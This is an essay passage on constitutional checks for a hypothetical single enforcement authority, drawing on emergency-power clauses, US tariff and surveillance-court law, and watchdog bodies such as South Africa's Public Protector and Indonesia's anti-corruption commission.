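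If Posner and Vermeule are right, a rising majority requirement could end measures that most people still sensibly want. In the example authority, 21 delegates out of 100 might vote to end an emergency because their own governments were hiding the weapon. But Posner and Vermeule's argument depends on voters and legislators who can correct a government's mistakes. People governed by a single enforcer may be unable to vote out its director, so errors that a democracy would eventually correct could last much longer.

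In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004) objected to Ackerman's scheme from the opposite side. They distrusted all talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of danger, including the idea of a set period in which different rules apply. Someone detained in the second week of an emergency has the same interest in a fair hearing as someone detained a year later. Ackerman answers that governments will detain people after an attack whatever the law says, so it is better to have rules that end the detentions. His scheme keeps a role for judges, but mainly as a backstop.

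### What emergency clauses grant

About 90% of constitutions have an emergency clause, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares these clauses. In 2017, 81% of them allowed the head of state to declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950, and 56% required another body to approve the declaration, up from 44%. About 69% of constitutions allowed the government to suspend rights. Only 15% of the clauses expressly prohibited dissolving the legislature during an emergency, and only about 36% of constitutions both set a time limit and required legislators to approve any extension.

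Bjørnskov and Voigt combine six features of a constitution's emergency provisions into an index that runs from 0, for the tightest limits on the executive, to 1, for no effective limits. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so one can infer little from the text of the provisions about what kind of government will use them. Hungary's 2011 constitution, which Orbán's party wrote, scores 0.71.

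Constitutional text seems to affect how governments behave in emergencies. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) studied what governments did after natural disasters and found more harm to basic human rights where emergencies were easier to declare. They thought the most plausible explanation for some of their results was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their earlier paper, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), suggested that constitutional limits affect even governments that came to power in a military coup.

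Governments also break the rules when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about 13%. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and violations were more likely where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. This may be because impatient governments skip the extra approval, or because an added requirement creates another way to violate the rules.

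During the pandemic the pattern changed. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were more likely in democracies, in countries with permissive emergency clauses, and in countries with better rule of law. All these findings are correlations, and violations may be easier to identify in countries with strong courts. The findings give founders some reason to make emergencies hard to declare, but no assurance that a director in a hurry would wait for every approval.

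### Emergencies in the United States

Defense One's *What Trump Could Do If He Declares a State of Emergency* (2018) explains that the US Constitution has no comprehensive rules for emergencies. Most of the rules therefore come from ordinary laws. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency alone. It originally let Congress end one by a majority vote in each house, which the president could not veto.

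That safeguard was a legislative veto, the kind of clause that the Supreme Court struck down in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. One house of Congress had overruled an official's decision to let a man stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the emergencies law to fit the ruling, which let the president veto attempts by Congress to end an emergency he had declared.

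With a full Senate, 51 senators and a majority of the House could once end an emergency. Congress now needs two thirds of each house to override a president's veto, so 34 senators can keep an emergency going. Under Ackerman's rule, 21 senators could eventually end one.

Weitzman (2021) recounts that President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border under the amended law on 15 February 2019, after Congress had refused him the money he wanted for a wall. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

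An emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do alone. *Manufactured Emergencies*, a 2020 article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the United States had been in at least one emergency at all times for forty years.

An emergency declaration gives the president powers under other laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency with a foreign cause. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and used the act to impose tariffs on nearly every country. Importers and twelve states sued in April. The US Court of International Trade ruled against most of the tariffs on 28 May, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Overturns “Reciprocal” and “Trafficking” Tariffs Imposed Under IEEPA* (2026). A federal appeals court largely agreed on 29 August,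 but it told the trade court to reconsider its order blocking the tariffs for everyone, according to Mondaq's *What You Need To Know Today*.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Court decided the case on the meaning of the act and left presidents free to declare emergencies much as before. Mondaq's *The IEEPA Tariffs Are Gone* reports that three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates such an important power. The three dissenters thought that regulating imports had long included taxing them.

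Trump ordered his replacement tariff the same day. National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies* (2026) explains that the law behind it allows such tariffs for only 150 days, in this case until 24 July, unless Congress extends them. A president therefore needs a vote in Congress to continue them, whereas the National Emergencies Act lets him continue unless his opponents win a vote to stop him.

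The courts took about ten months to reach a final decision, and importers kept paying the tariffs in the meantime. By August 2026 the government had processed nearly $100 billion in refunds, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?*. *The Supreme Court Blocked Trump’s Tariffs, But Americans Are Still Paying* (2026), published by Balls and Strikes, an outlet linked to the advocacy group Demand Justice, complains that the money went to the companies that paid the tariffs, while shoppers who had paid higher prices got nothing. Even if a later court can order full refunds, the money may not reach the people who bore the cost.

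### Sole authority to launch nuclear weapons

The American president's power to order a nuclear strike alone violates Ferejohn and Pasquino's principle, because he both decides that the danger is great enough and gives the order. The usual reason for giving him this power is speed. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, which might leave the president only a few minutes to respond before it destroyed American missiles in their silos.

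Warnings of attack can be false. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live computer system. Officers checked the warning against radar and satellite data and within minutes found no sign of an attack.

With warnings like these, waiting is better under the delay formula. If one warning in a hundred is real and a review would prevent a wrongful launch in half of all cases, then g is 0.5 and p is 0.01. Even a review that lasted until the missiles landed would be worthwhile, unless losing the chance to fire first were more than fifty times as bad as a wrongful launch. That seems unlikely, since American submarines could still retaliate. Supporters of sole authority reply that an enemy might try to kill the president, or the people he has to consult, before they could respond. Founders could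 partly answer this objection by naming several substitutes for each person.

The case for sole authority is much weaker when the president wants to strike first. No missiles are on their way, so the president doesn't have to decide within minutes. Since 2016, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill that would require a declaration of war before such a strike, but Congress has not passed it. The example authority's charter could make the same distinction by letting the director act alone to stop a weapon already in flight but requiring him to get approval before attacking a plant.

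### Ways to act fast

Approving emergency actions in advance allows them to be reviewed when delay does little harm. The assembly and the court could spend months on a plan that lets the service seal any laboratory where two independent tests find a named virus. The service could then act as soon as both tests came back positive. But someone still has to confirm that the conditions have been met, and if the service ran both tests, it would in effect be approving its own orders. The judges could instead choose the laboratories that run the tests. Advance approvals should also expire each year, or the service might gradually collect permission for almost anything.

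A reversible first step gives the court more time to finish its review. If sealing a plant cuts the rate of harm from 1% an hour to 0.1%, the court has more than three days to decide on destruction instead of eight hours. If even an hour's delay would be too long, the service could seal a plant on its own authority, provided it told the court immediately.

The seal should then expire automatically unless other branches renew it. Under Ackerman's scheme, each renewal would need a larger majority than the last. A fixed final date could instead force the service to leave while a real weapon was still inside. Ackerman criticised Poland's constitution for allowing only one extension, because he feared that a government facing a continuing danger would break the law. Rising majorities avoid that problem when nearly everyone agrees that the danger is real.

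After each emergency, delegates who had opposed it could lead an inquiry with access to the service's files. The authority should pay the owner of a wrongly damaged plant from the service's budget, which would give the service a reason to check its alarms. If the penalties were too heavy, though, officers might hesitate to act against a real weapon. The inquiry could avoid this by judging officers on what they knew at the time and punishing only those who invented or hid evidence.

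## Secret courts as a check on covert surveillance

If the example authority's inspectors announced their searches, the owner of a hidden weapon would have time to move it. The inspectors would therefore have to read messages and watch buildings without telling the people being watched. They would also have to keep their methods secret, or the next weapon-maker would learn to evade those methods.

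Ordinary judges also approve some searches without hearing the suspect. But someone whose phone the police have tapped usually learns of it later. His lawyer can then challenge the tap at a public trial, and a higher court can overrule the judge. None of this happens if the search stays secret. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their messages.

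Since 1978 the United States has relied on a court that meets in secret, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Chief Justice alone chooses all eleven of its judges from the ordinary federal trial courts.

### One application

Suppose the FBI suspects that an American engineer is secretly working for a foreign government and wants to read his email. An agent gathers the facts, and a Justice Department lawyer writes the application. FBI rules require a file containing a document that supports each factual statement in the application. The government must send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, according to the Department of Justice's annual letter to Congress (2026).

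The court's lawyers read the draft and question the government about it. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, wrote that these lawyers might meet government lawyers two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) commented that critics could take this as a sign that the two sides were working closely together.

To approve the final version, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and that he uses the email account. The judge can demand more facts, hold a hearing, strike out an account, shorten the surveillance or require regular reports on it. The engineer has no lawyer in the proceeding and does not know the case exists.

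An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government must apply again to extend it. It must also report any breach to the court, which can restrict or end the surveillance. The government can appeal a judge's refusal to a special court of review, but nobody appeals an approval. The engineer will probably learn of the order only if prosecutors want to use the results against him. Prosecutors gave such notice in six criminal cases in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American spy agencies.

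### Approving a whole programme

Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without an order for each person. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of information they want and submit rules for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and searching the collected messages. The court reviews these rules and the agencies' past compliance. Analysts then choose the targets themselves, and Justice Department lawyers check the National Security Agency's choices afterwards.

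According to ODNI, there were 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, compared with 606 under individual orders. Spending one hour on each Section 702 target would take about 175 judges working full time for a year. The court instead reviews the programme as a whole, which also lets it see patterns that no single application would reveal. But no judge checks whether a particular person should be a target. Rules loose enough to let in 1% of targets wrongly would affect about 3,500 people.

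The agencies can also collect messages that Americans send to a target, and may then search the collection for those Americans without a warrant. The FBI used 7,413 search terms about Americans in the year to November 2025, down from 57,094 two years earlier.

### How often the judges refuse

The figures below for the years up to 2023 are sums from *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table kept by the privacy group EPIC. The 2025 figures come from the Department of Justice's letter.

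| Years | Applications | Changed by the court | Refused, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2014 | 36,712 | about 550 (1.5%) | 12 (0.03%) |
| 2016–2023 | 6,463 | 1,515 (23%) | 319 (4.9%) |
| 2025 | 257 | 82 (32%) | 18 (7.0%) |

The judges may have become stricter, but the counting method also changed. The older figures cover only final applications. The newer ones, from the court system, also count changes to drafts and drafts that the government dropped after learning that a judge would refuse them. The two methods still give very different results for the same year. By the Justice Department's count of final applications, the court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance in 2025 and changed eight of them.

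In an October 2013 letter, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court responded to critics who called it a rubber stamp by saying that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the number was practically useless without knowing how forcefully the judges had pushed back. Under the definitions in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' report for 2024, a new reporting requirement or a shorter time limit counts as a substantive change, while removing a target from an order would count as a partial refusal.

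A low refusal rate could mean that the judges are lax or that the government prepares its applications well. Ordinary American judges also refuse very few applications for criminal wiretaps. A better test is whether the applications were accurate.

### Facts the judges never saw

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported on four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He found 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier given the CIA information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email to say that Page was not a CIA source. Four different judges had approved the applications. The department afterwards conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two.

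Page's case was unusual because politicians had made the surveillance public. The inspector general therefore examined 29 other applications. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and that all 25 he could check contained errors or unsupported statements. His final report in 2021 counted more than 400 breaches of the checking procedure in the 29 applications. The department considered only a handful of the errors important, so most of the surveillance may have been justified, although the department was judging its own work.

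The missing facts were in the FBI's files, so reading the applications more carefully would not have helped the judges much. The inspector general found those facts by comparing the applications with the files.

The court has also depended on the agencies to report their own breaches. In 2009 Walton found that the National Security Agency had been checking Americans' phone records against a list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the required standard of suspicion. He made the agency seek the court's approval for each search until it had fixed the problem. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misstatement about a major programme. In a 2022 opinion the court described improper FBI searches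 for information on people connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

### Advocates, published opinions and a privacy board

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents that revealed the phone-records programme. Congress responded in 2015 with a law that ended the bulk collection of those records and gave the court outside advocates, who are security-cleared experts, mostly lawyers. The judges must normally appoint one when an application raises a new or important legal question, and since 2024 they have normally had to do so for the yearly Section 702 reviews as well.

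The court made seven such appointments in 2024 and received 352 applications that year. ODNI (2025) announced that in January 2025 the court, after hearing from an advocate, refused to let the FBI use a secret surveillance technique. One case cannot show whether the judge would have refused without the advocate. Advocates also take no part in routine applications, which may raise no new legal question even when they contain factual errors, as the applications to surveil Page did.

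The 2015 law also requires the government to publish the court's important opinions after removing secrets. A 2024 law gave the government 180 days to review them for release. ODNI released three opinions from early 2025 within that time, one of them on the last day. But the deadline for a March 2026 ruling passed in September without its release, according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* (2026). In that ruling, the court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires, but it approved the programme for another year.

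The filters also make the official figures less reliable. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion article *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that unlogged searches are missing from both the audits and the yearly count. The FBI's director has said that more than 99% of its searches follow the rules. If analysts logged 1,000 searches, 990 of them proper, and made another 500 improper, unlogged searches through a filter, the true compliance rate would be 66%.

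A third check was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members can read classified files. In 2014 it found that the phone-records programme lacked an adequate legal basis and had made no concrete difference in any terrorism investigation it examined. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democrats, which left one member and no quorum. A report in the board's name that September found that the agencies had updated their privacy policies as a presidential order required, but by then the board had lost the members most likely to disagree with the administration.

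### The renewal fight of 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Lawmakers from both parties wanted agencies to get court approval before searching for an American's messages. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the National Security Agency, argued against requiring a second approval to look at information the government already held. The House rejected two longer renewals, and Congress extended the law to 30 April. Congress then extended it by another 45 days, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

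The House had also passed a three-year renewal without the court-approval rule. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* recounts that on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. The law expired a week later.

The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because the court's March approval runs until 17 March 2027. In November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he still wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate. Some senior Democrats wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met in January, while Senator Ron Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

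The expiry date gave the reformers bargaining power, but the yearly approval kept the programme going for nine months after its legal basis lapsed. The example authority's charter could avoid this by ending every court approval on the day the underlying power expires.

### Britain and Germany

In Britain a minister issues the most intrusive surveillance warrants, but a 2016 law requires a judicial commissioner to approve each one before it takes effect. Commissioners must have held high judicial office. In an urgent case the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner has up to three working days to decide whether to approve it. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies, so it can compare what they wrote in an application with what they did.

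People who suspect that an agency has watched them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving it. The tribunal can demand the agency's files and hold closed hearings. When it rejects a complaint, it usually does not say whether there was any surveillance. It first ruled against an intelligence agency in 2015, fifteen years after it began work, in a case that grew out of Snowden's disclosures.

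The tribunal can also be misled. In 2025 the BBC revealed that MI5, the domestic security service, had given false evidence to three courts, including the tribunal, about what it had told a BBC reporter about one of its agents. The reporter had notes and a recording, and MI5 apologised.

Germany's Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022, reviews the foreign intelligence service's surveillance abroad. A parliamentary committee elects its six judicial members for a single twelve-year term. Parliament created the council after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad. American law protects foreigners abroad much less than citizens. A world authority would have no foreigners, so the German principle suits it better than the American one.

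### Replacing the leak

Several of these checks improved only after someone leaked secrets to the press. Walton's 2009 ruling on phone records became public four years later, after Snowden's disclosures. British officials pressed *The Guardian* to destroy its copies of Snowden's files in London, but the newspaper kept reporting from New York. Snowden found refuge in Russia. A single enforcer might tolerate a free press, but no country would be beyond its reach, and no rival spy service would be looking for its misconduct.

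The inspector general's method would carry over best, because it needs access to files but no publicity. If auditors working for the assembly checked a random 10% of applications against the service's files, an officer who hid facts in one application would probably escape, but an officer who hid facts in ten would have about a 65% chance of having at least one of them audited (1 − 0.9^10). The court could also keep its own copy of the search logs and treat any tool that picks out one person's messages as a search, which would close the gap that the American filters opened.

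An advocate could argue against every application to search a particular site and against each yearly approval of a wider programme. The court, rather than the service, would decide when to publish the court's opinions. Anyone could complain without proof, as in Britain, but most people would never suspect a secret search. The service should therefore have to tell the owner of a searched plant within a year unless a judge grants more time. Telling owners would reveal some of the service's methods, and a careful weapon-maker might learn from them.

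These rules would still depend on the service obeying the court. Clayton's worry about internet companies suggests that when an agency needs outsiders to supply its data, they have a chance to ask for a valid order. Founders could preserve that check by leaving the data with companies in many countries and forbidding the service to run its own taps. The court should also send each order directly to the companies so they know it is genuine.

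## Watchdog bodies outside the three branches

If the auditors who compare the service's secret applications with its files work for the service, its director can tell them to stop. If they work for the assembly, a majority that likes the director may prefer not to hear what they find. If they work for the courts, the judges who approved the applications may not want to learn that they were misled. Some constitutions therefore give this kind of work to a body outside all three branches.

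### Jobs that suit none of the branches

Each branch has an interest in who counts the votes, who audits its accounts and who investigates its crimes. This is clearest in elections, where a party that controls both the legislature and the executive can write and apply the rules in its own favour.

In *Guarantor Institutions* (2021), the constitutional scholar Tarunabh Khaitan arrives at an independent electoral commission by ruling out other ways to run elections. Putting the opposition in charge, Khaitan argues, would only change which side benefits. If the government and the opposition ran elections together, they could shut out smaller parties. Judges can settle disputes about an election but lack the staff to run one. Bangladesh for a time had a chief justice form an interim government to oversee elections, which Khaitan thinks may have given the head of the judiciary too much practical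 power.

Khaitan calls such a commission a guarantor institution. It protects one constitutional norm that powerful people have the motive and the means to break. Both the norm and the body need to be hard to change, since a government that cannot repeal the norm could otherwise abolish the body. Relatedly, Scheppele (2009) also argues that legislatures, however well designed, are unsuited to some of the tasks that constitutions usually give them.

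In *The New Separation of Powers*, Bruce Ackerman (2000) recommends adding an "integrity branch" to fight corruption and a "democracy branch" to protect elections. He rejects the idea that every public task must belong to one of the three traditional branches. The American founders could hold that view because they were not planning for a large bureaucracy. The federal government had 2,597 civilian officials in 1802 and almost 1.9 million in 1997.

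Mark Tushnet's book *The New Fourth Branch* (2021) justifies these bodies mainly by conflicts of interest and concentrates on those that protect constitutional democracy. Khaitan's wider definition also covers bodies that handle tasks for which the three branches lack the time or skill. The norm a body protects need not be democratic, so the definition includes Iran's Guardian Council, which protects the Islamic character of the state.

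Khaitan also thinks earlier writers paid too much attention to catching wrongdoers. An anti-corruption agency reacts after someone has broken a rule, but an electoral commission has to run elections and a statistics office has to produce figures. These bodies therefore need staff and equipment as well as the right to criticise.

Tushnet worries that specialists will put their own mission above everything else. An anti-corruption agency, for example, may pursue a case even when that makes the country harder to govern. Khaitan accepts that this comes with specialisation and does not say whether it is good or bad. For the example authority, the danger would depend on the mission, since an investigator obsessed with finding traitors could paralyse the service, while an auditor obsessed with honest accounts would be tiresome.

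### Appointment, money and records

A watchdog is unlikely to pursue the people who choose its members, pay them or decide their next job. India's president appoints the chief election commissioner in consultation with the prime minister. The commissioner receives a judge's pay, serves a six-year term and can be removed only by impeachment. Ackerman credits the election commission with keeping elections credible in a country with a reputation for corruption. He reports that members of India's lower house had on average only a 25% chance of re-election, which suggests that incumbents were not rigging the results.

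He contrasts it with the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces the rules on campaign money. The commission has six members, three from each main party, and needs four votes to act. This prevents one party from using the commission against the other, but it also lets each party protect its own candidates by voting together.

Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic, wanted five branches of government. He feared that a legislature with the power to investigate officials would use it to dominate the executive, so he gave that power to a separate Control Yuan, modelled on the censors who watched officials in imperial China. The 1947 constitution, which Taiwan still uses, adopted his plan. The Control Yuan can impeach and censure officials and supervises the national audit. Two branches have to agree on appointments to it.

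Taiwan's president nominates the 29 members of the Control Yuan, and the legislature confirms them. In 2005 a legislature under opposition control refused to consider President Chen Shui-bian's nominees, and the Control Yuan had no members for three and a half years. The constitutional court ruled in 2007 that the legislature had a duty to vote, but the seats stayed empty until after the legislature's largest party won the presidency. Letting members stay until their successors take office would prevent such a gap, though a branch that liked the existing members could then block replacements indefinitely.

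Ackerman would protect a watchdog's funding by guaranteeing its members high salaries and giving the body a fixed percentage of government revenue. Without the percentage, politicians could leave a few well-paid members with no investigators. If the example authority gave its audit office 1% of a 5-billion-dollar budget, the office would have 50 million dollars a year whatever it found. The percentage should apply to the whole authority's income, since a director could shrink a fund based only on the service's declared spending by hiding some of that spending. Ackerman would also guarantee members careers in which they never have to serve under officials they once investigated.

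Auditors can do little with their funding if they can't see the service's records. If the service chose which files they saw, it could hide evidence of wrongdoing. Auditors should be able to copy files without asking permission, and to enter arsenals and count what is there.

### South Africa's Public Protector

A watchdog that finds wrongdoing may have the power to order a remedy, or only to publish a report. South Africa had to decide which power its Public Protector had. The office investigates misconduct in government. It began work in 1995, and the 1996 constitution retained it. The Protector serves a single seven-year term.

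In March 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported on work at President Jacob Zuma's private home in Nkandla. The state had planned security improvements, but the project had grown to include a swimming pool, an amphitheatre and a chicken run, at an estimated cost of 246 million rand, about 23 million dollars at the time. A statute gave her 30 days to investigate complaints like this against members of the executive. According to Khaitan, she read the limit as a guideline, because otherwise a slow investigation would have freed the official from having to answer the complaint. She told Zuma to repay a reasonable share of the cost of the features unrelated to security.

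Zuma did not pay. His police minister produced a report that described the pool as a water supply for fighting fires and found that Zuma owed nothing. The National Assembly, where Zuma's party had a majority, accepted his report. Opposition parties went to the Constitutional Court, which ruled unanimously on 31 March 2016 that the Public Protector's remedies bind officials unless a court sets them aside. Zuma had to comply with the remedies or challenge them in court, and the assembly could not excuse him by adopting its own report. The Treasury set the amount at about 7.8 million rand, and he paid it that year.

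Near the end of her term, Madonsela ordered a judicial inquiry into a wealthy family's influence over Zuma's government. Presidents normally appoint such inquiries, but because Zuma was implicated, she told him to let the chief justice choose the judge. Zuma challenged this too and lost.

Her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, took office in October 2016 with the same legal powers and used them very differently. In 2017, in a report meant to cover an old bank rescue, she ordered parliament to begin changing the central bank's constitutional mandate. A court set that order aside within two months. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld an order that she personally pay part of the central bank's legal costs, and found that she had not been honest about her investigation. Judges also overturned several of her other reports. The 2016 ruling made her mistakes more damaging, because people who disagreed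 with her orders could not simply ignore them.

Appointing the Public Protector had been easier than removing her. The constitution requires 60% of the National Assembly to approve an appointment, and in 2016 the governing party held 62% of the seats, enough to approve her without other parties' votes. Removal requires two thirds, and by 2023 the party held less than 60% of the seats, so it needed opposition votes. On 11 September 2023 the assembly voted 318 to 43 to remove her for misconduct and incompetence, about a month before her term was due to end.

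The long delay helped to protect her independence, but it also left a poor watchdog in place for years. President Cyril Ramaphosa had suspended her in June 2022, the day after she announced that she had sent him questions about a theft at his farm. One court thought the suspension might have been retaliation, but the Constitutional Court later held that it was lawful. A person under investigation should not decide whether to suspend the watchdog, even when there are good reasons to do so. The example authority could leave that decision to its judges, or to a panel drawn by lot from its other watchdogs.

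### Indonesia's anti-corruption commission

Indonesia's anti-corruption commission had far more power than the Public Protector but less secure legal protection. It began work in 2003 and could tap phones, make arrests and prosecute suspects without going through the police or public prosecutors. It won convictions against a chief justice of the Constitutional Court and a speaker of parliament.

An ordinary law governed the commission, and in September 2019 parliament rewrote that law in less than two weeks. The new law placed the commission within the executive and made its staff civil servants. It also created a supervisory board that had to approve every wiretap, search and seizure. Large student protests did not stop the change. In 2021 the commission dismissed more than fifty employees, including some of its best-known investigators, after they failed a civil-service test that included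 questions about their political and religious views. That year the Constitutional Court struck down the approval requirement but left most of the law in force.

Indonesia's legislators did not have to legalise corruption or abolish the commission to weaken it. This supports Khaitan's argument for entrenching the body that enforces a norm as well as the norm itself. If the example authority's assembly could rewrite the watchdogs' powers by a simple majority, a director who controlled that majority could take over the watchdogs without dismissing anyone.

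### Dismissal in the United States

American law places inspectors general inside government departments to look for waste and crime. They can demand documents and publish their findings, and they report to both Congress and the head of the department. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them by email, citing changing priorities. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons first, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. In January 2025 Trump also removed the Democrats from the surveillance privacy board.

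Members of some commissions had stronger protection against dismissal. Since 1914 the law had let a president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these grounds. The US Supreme Court upheld his power to do so by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

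Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame. Officials who use that power on his behalf must answer to him, so he must be able to dismiss them. Congress accepted this in 1789 for the first heads of departments. A 1935 decision had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will, reasoning that the commission's work was not really executive, but it now enforces about 80 statutes, makes binding rules and takes companies to court. Roberts added that officials who escape the president's control often become more obedient to Congress. If Congress could protect any office it reasonably chose, it could also remove most of the Justice Department from the president's control.

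Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that the Constitution's text, its history and the long practice of all three branches allow Congress to limit the grounds for dismissal. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes her objection that the majority turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into permission to defy them. Slaughter said that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

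Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority, but the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that he saw a danger in leaving the president in control of the large legislative and judicial powers Congress had also given these agencies. He wants to return those powers to Congress and the courts.

The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was exceptionally broad. But the Court left some questions open, including the position of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. On the same day, it let Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, stay in office while she contests her removal. The Court also accepted that a body with no executive power may keep its protection from removal. An American watchdog that only investigates and reports may therefore be easier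 to protect than one that can order a remedy, as South Africa's can.

Roberts's argument is strongest for a body like the FTC, which can make rules for private companies and punish those that break them. The FTC is an ordinary regulator by Khaitan's definition, since the Constitution does not protect it. Roberts's argument is weaker for a body that investigates the president, because a president who dismisses his own investigator makes it harder for voters to know what to blame him for. It would be weaker still in a single enforcer, whose director might never face voters.

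### Who watches the watchdog

A watchdog body can itself become corrupt or fall under someone's control. In November 2023, Jakarta police named Firli Bahuri, the chairman of Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, as a suspect in extorting money from a minister in a case the commission was handling. He denied it. A second watchdog could look for such abuses, but it would seem to need a third to watch it, and so on.

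The chain of watchdogs can be short, because each one adds less than the one before. Suppose an honest watchdog catches 80% of abuses, a captured one catches none, and each has a 20% chance of being captured. A single watchdog then catches 64% of abuses on average. Adding a second to watch the first raises this to 70.4%, if the second, when honest, finds and corrects half of all captures. Adding a third to watch the second in the same way raises it only to about 71%.

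The figures assume that nobody captures several bodies at once. If one bloc appoints all three and captures them together, the second and third add nothing. The figures also assume that the second body checks the watchdog's work afterwards. Indonesia's supervisory board instead had to approve searches in advance. If the second body had to approve every investigation this way and wrongly refused 15% of them, the watchdog would catch only about 60% of abuses, fewer than it would catch alone.

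A better reply to the objection is that a body with one narrow task and no force is less dangerous to trust than the body it watches. A corrupt auditor of the example authority could publish a false report, but he could not seize a plant or arrest a judge. The service could answer with its own records, and the court could decide between them. Ackerman warns against giving a watchdog too broad a task, because it could then disrupt more of the government's work and would be a more tempting target for political vendettas. He also asks whether such a body should have the power to investigate top elected officials. In a single enforcer, exempting the director from investigation would be hard to justify, because the director is the person who most needs watching.

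A watchdog with no weapons of its own can still control the use of force if others must act on its word. If the machines that carry the service's weapons obey whoever the election office names as director, the office can give someone control of the whole force by reporting a false count. A laboratory whose test results authorise raids has a similar power.

A watchdog also fails when people treat its silence as proof that all is well. Khaitan notes that a captured guarantor can lend legitimacy to the destruction of the norm it was supposed to protect. An audit office that found nothing wrong year after year might lead the assembly to give up its own inquiries. An investigator who can read the judges' private messages may also be able to blackmail them, even if his official task is narrow.

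Founders can reduce the first danger by letting others repeat the watchdog's work. An election office can publish the result from every polling place so anyone can add up the totals. Two laboratories can test the same sample. But outsiders cannot repeat an audit of a secret arsenal, so the authority would need at least two teams of auditors, each appointed by a different body, and both teams would have to count the weapons themselves.

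## Rome and Venice as divided governments that lasted

A few governments that combined vetoes, short terms and watchdogs lasted for centuries. The Roman Republic lasted from about 509 BC until its generals destroyed it in the first century BC. Merchant nobles ruled Venice under an elected head of state, and it stayed independent until Napoleon conquered it in 1797. By comparison, the written constitutions that Elkins and colleagues counted lasted 17 years on average.

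### Polybius and the mixed constitution

In *The Histories* (1923 translation), the Greek historian Polybius tried to explain how Rome had conquered most of the Mediterranean world in under 53 years. He gave much of the credit to Rome's constitution.

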